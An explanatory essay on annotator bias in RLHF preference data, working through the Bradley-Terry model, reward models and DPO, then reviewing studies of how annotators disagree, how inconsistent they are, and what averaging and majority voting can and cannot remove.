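# Annotator bias in preference data: what can be removed, and what the remainder means for aggregated human feedback

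## How human judgments become training data, and what bias means in them

Preference data are records of which of two answers a person preferred. AI developers use them to train language models to give answers that people like, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called annotators, labellers or raters. Some prefer long answers, bulleted lists, or answers that agree with them. When such tendencies enter the data and, through it, the model, researchers call this annotator bias.

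RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two others: instruction tuning, in which developers show a model many questions with good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify, such as mathematics. Preference training targets qualities that are hard to quantify, above all style and tone. Developers also use AI systems to supply some of the judgments, and according to Lambert the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

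### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Lambert prints two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to show how much format can vary. One is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other has headings, numbered steps for tonight, a list of daily habits, a rule of thumb, and a closing remark that a clinician can help if the trouble persists. Suppose a developer's model has produced both, and an annotator has to choose between them.

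The annotator typically marks a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Five points are common, though some early projects used eight because an even number rules out ties. Lambert notes that even those projects then reduced each mark to a choice between the two answers. The training data consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the annotator thought the answer better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The data also doesn't record the reason for the choice. Our annotator may have picked the long answer for its remark about the clinician, its tidy headings or its length, and the entry would be the same.

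The developer uses many such records to build a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Engineers usually start with the instruction-tuned language model itself and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. They then train the whole model so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. This requires a rule that connects scores with choices, and nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

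The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a score, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores are each chosen half the time. If the long answer about sleep scores 1 point higher than the short one, its chance of being chosen is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With a gap of 2 points, it is about 88%. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the long answer's chance of being chosen. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged.

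Training the reward model minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over all records, where the gap is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If the long answer currently scores 1 higher than the short one, a record in which the annotator chose the long answer has a loss of 0.31 and pushes the scores apart. A record in which the annotator chose the short answer has a loss of 1.31 and pulls the scores together more strongly. These effects balance when the model's probabilities match the observed choices. If 73 of 100 annotators chose the long answer, the best-fitting model scores it about 1 higher.

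A gap of 1 fits a hundred people who would each pick the long answer about three times in four, but it fits just as well if 73 people would always pick it and 27 never would. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), treats training on feedback as a kind of voting. It points out that the standard method assumes annotators are interchangeable and interprets their conflicts as noisy observations of one common truth. Under that assumption, the 27 who didn't pick the long answer made a mistake, but they may simply have wanted something else.

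The last stage changes the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy at this point, and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible answers. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. Left unchecked, this would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form:

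$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to 1. A score gap of 1 therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that the reference model produces the long and the short answer equally often. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ideal policy produces the long one 88% of the time that it produces either, and with $\beta = 0.1$ practically always. Annotators who leaned towards length in 73% of cases have produced a model that hardly ever answers briefly. Real training stops short of this ideal, but Halpern and colleagues give the same warning: errors that look minor in the scores can grow large when developers optimise against them.

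Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. The trick is to solve the formula above for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, leaving a comparison between the policy and the reference model. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the long answer while halving that of the short one, the implied gap is 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance that an annotator prefers the long answer. DPO puts these implied gaps into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy directly until they fit the recorded choices. DPO is simpler to run, but it uses the same judgments and makes the same assumption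 about the people who made them.

### Giving the annotator a term in the equation

Nothing in the formulas so far distinguishes one annotator from another, or a good answer from one with a feature that annotators happen to like. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, a paper that proposes a correction to DPO, supply the missing term. They choose an attribute, meaning a feature such as length or a name that signals a gender, and write $\delta(y) = 1$ if an answer has it and $\delta(y) = 0$ if it does not. Annotator $k$ then acts on a perceived score

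$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r(x,y) + \theta_k\,\delta(y)$$

where $\theta_k$ is that annotator's bias towards the attribute. A positive value adds to the score of every answer with the attribute, a negative value subtracts from it, and zero gives back the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose the attribute is length and $\theta_k = 1$. If the two answers about sleep are equally good, this annotator picks the long one 73% of the time. If the short one is better by one point, the bias cancels the difference and the annotator picks each answer half the time. If both answers are long, or both short, the bias has no effect and the annotator judges as an unbiased one would.

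Annotators differ, so it helps to divide $\theta_k$ in two:

$$\theta_k = \bar\theta + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \sum_k \varepsilon_k = 0$$

The shared bias $\bar\theta$ is the average bias of the annotators in the pool, and the individual deviation $\varepsilon_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias minus that average. Three annotators with biases of 2.0, 1.2 and −0.2 towards long answers have a shared bias of 1.0 and individual deviations of 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2. The bias is shared only as an average, since the third annotator slightly dislikes long answers. Because $\bar\theta$ depends on the pool, a developer who hires different people gets a different value.

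People are not constant either. Part of this inconstancy is already in the Bradley-Terry model, which gives only probabilities. At a gap of 1, an annotator who judges the same pair twice, independently, will contradict the earlier choice 39% of the time. The bias itself may also move. Someone who has just read a dozen long answers may have less patience with the next. Ferrara and colleagues hold each annotator's $\theta_k$ fixed, but one can add a term for the occasion $t$:

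$$\theta_{k,t} = \bar\theta + \varepsilon_k + u_{k,t}$$

with $u_{k,t}$ averaging zero over a person's working life as an annotator. The three parts behave differently when developers pool judgments, because $u_{k,t}$ changes from one judgment to the next, $\varepsilon_k$ stays with the person, and $\bar\theta$ is there in the average however many judgments one collects from the same pool.

### What "bias" can mean

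$\theta_k$ measures a pull towards an attribute, but the notation does not settle whether that pull is a fault. The word "bias" was in use before it suggested wrongdoing. The philosopher Thomas Kelly writes in *Bias* (2022) that it entered English in the 1500s, and that the uses that interest him go back to lawn bowls, where makers weighted one side of the ball with lead so that it would run in a curve, which was part of the game. Writers on algorithms still use the word sometimes as a description and sometimes as an accusation, and Danks and London (2017) argue in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that this mixed usage causes much confusion about when bias calls for a response.

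In statistics, bias is a systematic difference between an estimate and its target. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes it from random error, which may distort any one result but "balances out on the average". This definition is neutral, and it can't be applied until someone specifies the target. In preference data, the target might be the average preference of the model's users, the average preference of the general public, or the verdict of experts, and the same set of judgments can be biased relative to one of these but not another.

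For Kelly, bias in the objectionable sense is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, as when a referee who ought to be impartial favours one team. He also allows an innocent sense for things like biased coins, which depart from a standard without deserving blame. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this innocent sense. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), disputes that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. If Berker is right, calling $\theta_k$ a bias already criticises the annotator.

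Kelly's account of objectionable bias also faces a difficulty. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a referee who always penalises the wrong player in one type of collision, and does so equally often for both teams. The referee departs from the rules systematically, but we would call this incompetence rather than bias. Kelly's general answer to such cases is that he is sharpening a useful concept and accepts some distance from ordinary speech at the margins. The reviewer thinks the distance is too great. This dispute matters little for training, because a reward model fitted to systematic mistakes reproduces them just as it reproduces systematic favouritism. Kelly's account is more useful for explaining why people argue about bias. Johnson (2024) points out in *Varieties of Bias* that people who disagree about which norms are genuine will also disagree about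 who is biased.

Johnson defends a third, more permissive view, on which a bias is anything that tips a mind or a machine towards one conclusion when the evidence allows several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, and without some such assumption it could not settle on one interpretation of a shaded picture. Biases in this sense include both harmful stereotypes and useful assumptions, so calling something a bias does not show which it is. An annotator with such a bias has at least a point of view. Kelly replies that many standard cases of bias are not best understood in this way. Johnson's view suits the annotator's job rather well, because the instruction to "choose the better answer" often isn't enough to settle the choice, so something else has to.

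A preference for long answers shows how much the three meanings of bias can differ. Ferrara and colleagues measured this preference in MultiPref, a public collection of judgments by 227 annotators. When one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time, or at log-odds of 0.99. If a developer wants to know what users prefer, these judgments contain no statistical bias as long as users pick the longer answer as often as the annotators did, but they overstate its appeal by 0.99 log-odds if users do not care about length.

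Suppose the developer has told annotators to reward information and disregard padding. An annotator who picks the long answer about sleep because it mentions the clinician has followed the instruction, but one who picks it because it looks thorough has not, even if every user would choose the same way. A judgment can therefore match its statistical target perfectly and still violate a norm. If there is no such instruction and both answers are accurate, an annotator who prefers a full explanation to a brief one is expressing a point of view, not making a mistake. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that length "has no natural target", since a longer answer is sometimes better. Few people would defend a preference for answers signed with one group's names in this way, however many annotators shared it.

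All these cases produce the same record, in which the long answer is chosen and the short answer is rejected. How much of the pull behind such records can developers remove by averaging over many people, or by estimating $\theta_k$ and correcting for it? Whatever remains, including the differences that are nobody's fault, still has to go into one model or several, so developers need a rule for combining conflicting judgments. Both a statistical target and a norm have to come from somebody, so it also matters whether anyone's judgments are fit to be the standard for everyone else's.

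## How much annotators differ from one another and from themselves

Some of the clearest early evidence of how annotators differ comes from hate speech detection, where projects usually had a few people rate each post and averaged the ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked how much such ratings depend on the rater. They had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearwords.

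On the anti-Black posts, a person's score on a scale of racist beliefs correlated at −0.57 with how racist that person found the posts, so this scale accounts statistically for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Political conservatism correlated at −0.44. Race made less difference. Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59, and their ratings of racism did not differ significantly. More conservative annotators also gave the posts in African American English higher toxicity ratings. Sap and colleagues then ran a study closer to ordinary data collection, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, six per post. Those who scored high on racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, though fewer of the other associations were replicated.

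### Background and habit

These correlations concern averages over a handful of similar posts. Predicting what one person will say about one text is harder, and demographic information helps little. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) pooled five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each rating and varied the information it received about the annotator. One version was given only the text, another was also given the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and another was given an arbitrary ID number in place of those demographics.

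Orlikowski and colleagues found that giving a model annotators' demographics improved its predictions of their ratings a little. Giving it their ID numbers helped much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers brought no substantial further gain. An ID number carries no information in itself, so the model must have learned each person's habits from their other ratings, and those habits must be fairly steady from one text to the next. For people the model had never encountered, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone. The earlier gain from demographics had come mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which identified them as an ID number would.

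This is compatible with the toxicity findings, where beliefs also predicted more than race did. Two people of the same age, race and education can hold opposite views about free speech.

An annotator's background may also affect their ratings more on some occasions than on others. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating, 60 of them discussed their own experience of the topic with a chatbot and received a summary of what they had said. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the 44 who went straight to the posts. People recruited for their direct experience of the topic gave about the same harm ratings as everyone else. The ratings seem to have depended more on what annotators had been thinking about just before the task than on which group they belonged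 to.

The participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped for more sensitivity to harm. Munir and colleagues reply that agreement fell after the conversations, whereas it should have risen if everyone were following the same hint. This does not settle the question, since some people may take a hint more readily than others. The posts were also unusually ambiguous by design, so the effect on ordinary material is probably smaller.

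### How often annotators disagree about model answers

This kind of analysis is rarely possible with preference data, because most large public datasets contain one judgment per comparison or merge several into one. Two exceptions come up repeatedly in research on annotator bias.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents scores that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to model answers. The participants include samples chosen to match the UK and US censuses, and a pseudonymous ID links each score to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so their scores reflect their own standards.

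MultiPref, where Ferrara and colleagues measured the preference for long answers, has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, reports that about 26% of the judgments are ties. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that more than 30% of the examples in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a similar collection, contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of these cases. A developer who collects one judgment per comparison can't see this disagreement. *ResponseRank* imitates that practice by drawing one of MultiPref's four judgments at random for training and ignoring the ties.

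Annotators can disagree much more when the question is a matter of taste. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers chose between texts by two models, and alpha averaged 0.048, so one reader's choice barely helped predict another's.

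### Severity and taste

A low alpha doesn't show what annotators disagree about. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) studied this by re-analysing their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised a sentence's emotion in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model's emojis for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 judgments with none missing.

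The scores of any two raters correlated at only 0.17 or 0.18, which Sadab and Sakhawat at first called "low but positive agreement". Correlation only measures whether two people's scores rise and fall together, so someone who gives 1, 2 and 3 to three answers correlates perfectly with someone who gives 3, 4 and 5. The three raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so the most generous scored nearly one and a half points above the strictest. Alpha, which takes such differences into account, was 0.014. Differences between raters accounted for 22% of the variation in the scores, and differences between models for 0.7%.

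Severity matters less for comparisons than for scores. An annotator who adds 1.5 points to everything still picks the same winner from every pair, just as adding a constant to all scores leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. But these raters also disagreed about which models were better. Leaving out one of the three raters changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

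Length explained part of the disagreement between the three raters, even though responses were only one to five emojis long. Each additional emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but had no clear effect on the third's (−0.02). These are three values of $\theta_k$, the annotator's bias towards an attribute, in points instead of log-odds. Their average, the shared bias, is 0.13, which doesn't describe any of the three raters well.

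### The same person, asked again

Researchers can measure how consistent annotators are by giving them the same comparison twice, though few have done so with preference data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The choices originally marked "slightly better" were the unstable ones, and the researchers used only the "much better" choices in their later tests.

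Agreement of 68% can occur even if no one changed their mind. Suppose no one marks a tie and the gap between the two answers' scores stays at about 1.4, so an annotator picks the preferred answer 80% of the time. Two independent choices then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. With 75 comparisons, the estimate is also uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way.

Similarity judgments look steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than quality, and one point is also a lenient threshold. It is a quarter of the scale's range, and on a preference scale it is enough to turn "A slightly better" into a tie.

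### Do the answers express preferences at all?

An annotator can choose an answer without preferring it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think this happens often enough that developers should check for it before they consider how to combine judgments. They draw on two earlier findings. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were only weakly related. He concluded that these people had no opinion to report, and called such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic found that people often build a preference when asked, out of whatever seems relevant at that moment, rather than recall one they already have. This is why a treatment with a "90% survival rate" attracts different choices from one with a "10% mortality rate".

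Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types. They looked for these types in PRISM by finding 44 cases where one person had scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | One person's scores for an identical answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task demands it | "Hello", with a polite greeting in return: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
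| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | A reply that merely repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

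The neutral reply about Kanye West shows how a constructed preference could arise. An annotator who is thinking about balance will find it fair, but the same annotator may find it evasive on another day. Each score depends on what came to mind, so neither is random.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases can't show how common any of this is in PRISM as a whole. The figure of 25 out of 44 is only the share of non-attitudes among conflicting scores. Three scores for one greeting make three conflicting pairs, so "Hello" may account for three of the cases. The researchers relied on their own view of whether anybody could plausibly care about the content, and unsurprisingly classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Only four cases involved contested values, where the researchers expect these problems to matter most.

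The paper also reports broader figures for PRISM, but these are hard to interpret. Its main text counts 683 pairs of similar exchanges scored by the same person, with a gap of 15 points or more in 136 of them (20%). An appendix applies the same thresholds but counts 43,933 pairs, with such a gap in 55%. More importantly, 70 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt but different answers, and giving different scores to different answers is what the task requires.

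In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. No prompt was repeated, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts to test whether wording affects an annotator's scores. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

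Individual swings like this do not necessarily change the average. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of the annotators scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were 48 and 49. In the reactor pair the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording had shifted many people's scores in the same direction.

Four other pairs differed in substance, and the researchers decided in advance which prompt in each pair deserved the higher harm score. In 8% of these comparisons, the annotator scored the other prompt higher by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, but concede that the annotator might have unusual values or have misread the scale. A single researcher decided which pairs were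 equivalent and which prompts were worse, and with seven pairs in all, one questionable decision affects the results considerably.

### The 13-point gap

The paper's most consequential claim is that inconsistent annotators are also more lenient. Without repeated prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure of inconsistency. They used language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and computed for each annotator $k$ and theme $m$

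$$I_{k,m} = \frac{\text{variance of } k\text{'s scores within theme } m}{\text{average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from all of } k\text{'s scores}}$$

An annotator who scores all privacy prompts about the same has a ratio well below 1. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary. When the researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, the half with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

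They then simulated the small panels that developers often use by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and recording whether a majority scored it as harmful (above 50). According to the paper's main text, filtering out the high-ratio annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the low-ratio half judges and 11 when only the high-ratio half does, but has no explanation of how these counts yield 18.6%.

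The ratio is a poor substitute for asking someone the same question again, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Annotators as a group gave 28 points to a request about how a school records grades, and 51 to one about the personal details it keeps on its pupils. Someone who makes such distinctions will have a higher ratio than someone who scores every privacy prompt at 90. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect the difference between people who judge each prompt separately and people who condemn the whole theme. Filtering by the ratio changes the verdicts, but it may also remove considered opinions.

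Most annotators' ratios were below 1, and they varied continuously rather than separating into a good group and a bad one. Demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of this variation. In the statistical model, the variance between themes was 0.036 and the variance between annotators was 0.008, so the theme mattered considerably more than the annotator.

Defenders of the usual method can argue that a person who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which Bradley-Terry handles well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading of their results for many constructed preferences, but they object that the model would treat an arbitrary choice between two greetings the same way, although that choice expresses no preference. A more complex noise model with terms for each annotator and item could fit both kinds of response, but a developer would still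 want to keep the weak preferences and discard the arbitrary choices.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies than missing preferences. The paper's evidence against it is that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. I don't think this rules out inattention for greetings, because annotators who skim will skim those first, even if they read carefully when a question looks difficult.

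Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they acknowledge that whether any of this changes the models developers train is still an open question. They also say that preference data may become less important as developers rely more on tasks with checkable results, though they expect human judgments to remain central to safety training and personalization.

### Distress as a possible source of bias

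If one person's judgments vary from day to day, working conditions might push those judgments in a particular direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress come to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer quick, strong emotional validation. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on preference data.

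Their model gives each answer a score $r(x,y \mid s)$ that depends on the annotator's state $s$. The reward model is then fitted to an average over the states that occurred during the work:

$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Suppose a rested annotator is indifferent between a consoling answer and a practical one, while a distressed annotator scores the consoling one 2 points higher and picks it 88% of the time. If people make half of their judgments in each state, the consoling answer wins 69% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.8 points between the two answers. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions only makes that estimate more precise. If distress were rare and didn't push judgments in a consistent direction, it would behave like ordinary noise.

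The occasion term $u_{k,t}$ averages to zero over a person's working life, so it cannot represent constant strain. Such strain would count towards the person's individual deviation, or towards the shared bias if all the annotators in the pool worked under it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways in which distress could affect preference data. Workers who also label harmful content may still be distressed when they compare answers, or the answers themselves may be upsetting. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on preference comparison. The audit plan contains five predictions with minimum effect sizes, and testing some of them would require company data. It also includes a pilot study that would measure the wording and structure of supportive replies from publicly available models. The pilot could show that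 models validate feelings too eagerly, but other causes could produce the same style. Linking it to distress would require records of what annotators had seen and how long they had worked, which public datasets usually lack.

### Reading the question differently

Two annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each will give the same judgment when asked again, so repeating comparisons can reveal non-attitudes but not this difference in interpretation. Psychologists call the problem a failure of measurement invariance. They look for it by interviewing people about how they understood the question or by comparing patterns of answers across groups.

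Participants in PRISM also described in their own words how an AI model should behave, which gives some evidence of how far such readings can diverge. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed all 1,500 descriptions. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of participants. But among those who wanted truthfulness, some meant claims with sources, others meant the opinions of experts, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. If told to choose the more truthful answer, these people would judge by different criteria. The descriptions averaged only 40 words, and two people who independently coded a sample reached only moderate agreement, so the boundaries between these meanings are uncertain.

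Smaller changes in wording reduce agreement less. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten experienced annotators rated examples under paraphrased versions of the same instructions. Their agreement fell by about 0.07 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An earlier study cited in the paper found a drop from 0.81 to 0.72.

Annotators may read a word differently from the developer because they misunderstand it or because they disagree about what it should mean. Someone who thinks a truthful answer must include unpopular views may keep thinking so even after the developer has defined "truthful" otherwise. Developers can test for this by giving annotators the definition and asking again. This removes the disagreement that came from the question, so whatever remains is more likely to reflect what people value.

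On present evidence, the best candidates for stable traits are how severely a person rates, how much weight they give to length, and the standards of offensiveness that go with their beliefs. These recur across many items, which is why an annotator's ID number predicts ratings so well, and they belong in the individual deviation $\varepsilon_k$. Conflicting scores from the same person for an identical answer are instability, and the retest suggests they are most common where the initial preference was slight. Different readings of the question look like traits in the data and would also end up in $\varepsilon_k$, but a developer can change them by rewriting the instructions. None of these studies measured traits, instability and different readings in the same people, so their relative sizes are unknown.

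## What averaging over many annotators removes and what it leaves

Developers usually deal with differences between annotators by pooling their judgments. If the pool leans towards some attribute, they can estimate that lean and subtract it from everyone's judgments. The objection is that this correction fits an average that may not match any actual annotator.

### A balanced pool of biased people

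If four annotators with biases towards long answers of +2.5, +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5 judge many pairs in which the long and the short answer are equally good, they pick the long answer 92%, 82%, 62% and 38% of the time, which averages 69%. Subtracting their shared bias of 1 leaves biases of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and they now pick the long answer 82%, 62%, 38% and 18% of the time. The average is now exactly 50%, but all four annotators are still biased, and the fourth has moved from half a point away from neutral to one and a half.

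Subtracting the shared bias $\bar\theta$ leaves the individual deviations $\varepsilon_k$ unchanged. It is still unclear whether those deviations do any harm once a model is trained on the judgments.

Differences between annotators make the shared bias harder to measure. A developer observes choices, so averaging over annotators averages their choice probabilities, not their biases. The pool's 69% corresponds to log-odds of 0.78, although the average bias is 1. The gap arises because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. Raising a bias from −0.5 to 0.5 shifts an annotator's choices by 24 percentage points, but raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 shifts them by only 11, so the votes underweight the most biased annotators.

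Ferrara and colleagues encountered this effect in an experiment with sixty simulated annotators, whose true biases they knew because they had set them. They took existing pairs of model answers and added signatures, using first names that earlier studies had classed as typical of women or men and of Black or white people. The annotators' average bias towards names typical of Black people was 1.13, but their votes implied a bias of only 0.70 when two answers differed only in that respect. A third of the annotators had been set to lean the other way on this attribute. On names typical of women, where the groups of annotators agreed, the average bias was 1.00 and the votes implied 0.95.

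Which number to subtract depends on where the developer subtracts it. A reward model fitted to the four annotators' choices between equally good answers learns a tilt of 0.78, so taking off 1 would push it towards short answers. Taking 0.78 off each annotator's own bias, on the other hand, leaves the pool choosing the long answer 54% of the time. And 0.78 is right only when the answers are equally good:

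| How much better the long answer is | Pool's choice of the long answer | Bias implied by the votes |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 31% | 1.22 |
| −1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 69% | 0.78 |
| +1 | 83% | 0.61 |
| +2 | 93% | 0.52 |

Every row describes the same four people. No single numerical correction works for all the rows, and no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits them perfectly. Averaging hides the individual deviations, but they have still changed the shape of the curve that the reward model is trained to fit.

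### Judgments that err together

The case for a large pool also depends on annotators making different mistakes. Suppose that each of $m$ judgments misses the target by a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, that these errors average zero in the long run, and that the errors of any two judgments have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

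If $\rho$ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. With 100 annotators and $\rho = 0.1$, the bracket is 10.9, so averaging them reduces the variance about as much as averaging nine independent annotators. With the same $\rho$, a thousand annotators are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and no pool is equivalent to more than ten, because the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$.

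Annotators at the same company have several reasons to make the same errors, including shared guidelines, tools and schedules. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. Averaging their labels reduces error only as much as averaging the labels of about 48 independent annotators. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

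Averaging over enough independent pools cancels correlated errors, but not a bias $b$ that all the pools share. The expected squared error of the mean is $b^2$ plus the variance above, and only the variance depends on $m$. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's figures, if strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of choosing one kind of answer by 15 points, the overall chance rises by 3 points, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.2.

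The same reasoning applies to one person who judges many items. Twenty-five judgments from each of four annotators are not a hundred independent judgments, because each person's bias affects all 25 of their judgments. Suppose a developer draws annotators at random from a large workforce whose biases are as spread out as those of our four. The average bias of a pool of four typically differs from the workforce's average by about 0.56, however many comparisons each person judges. Increasing the pool to 100 people reduces the typical difference to 0.11.

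### Majorities

Developers who collect several judgments per comparison sometimes keep only the majority's choice. The classic argument for trusting majorities is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote independently between a right and a wrong option, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

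The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right less than 0.1% of the time.

An ordinary shared bias can make each annotator pick the worse answer more often than the better one. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 0.8 points, but every annotator has a 1-point bias towards the longer one. The bias outweighs the difference in quality by 0.2 points, so each annotator picks the short answer 45% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 annotators picks it 16% of the time. If the short answer is better by 1.2 points, each annotator picks it 55% of the time and the majority picks it 84% of the time. Majority voting therefore makes labels more accurate when the difference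 in quality outweighs the shared bias, and less accurate when it doesn't.

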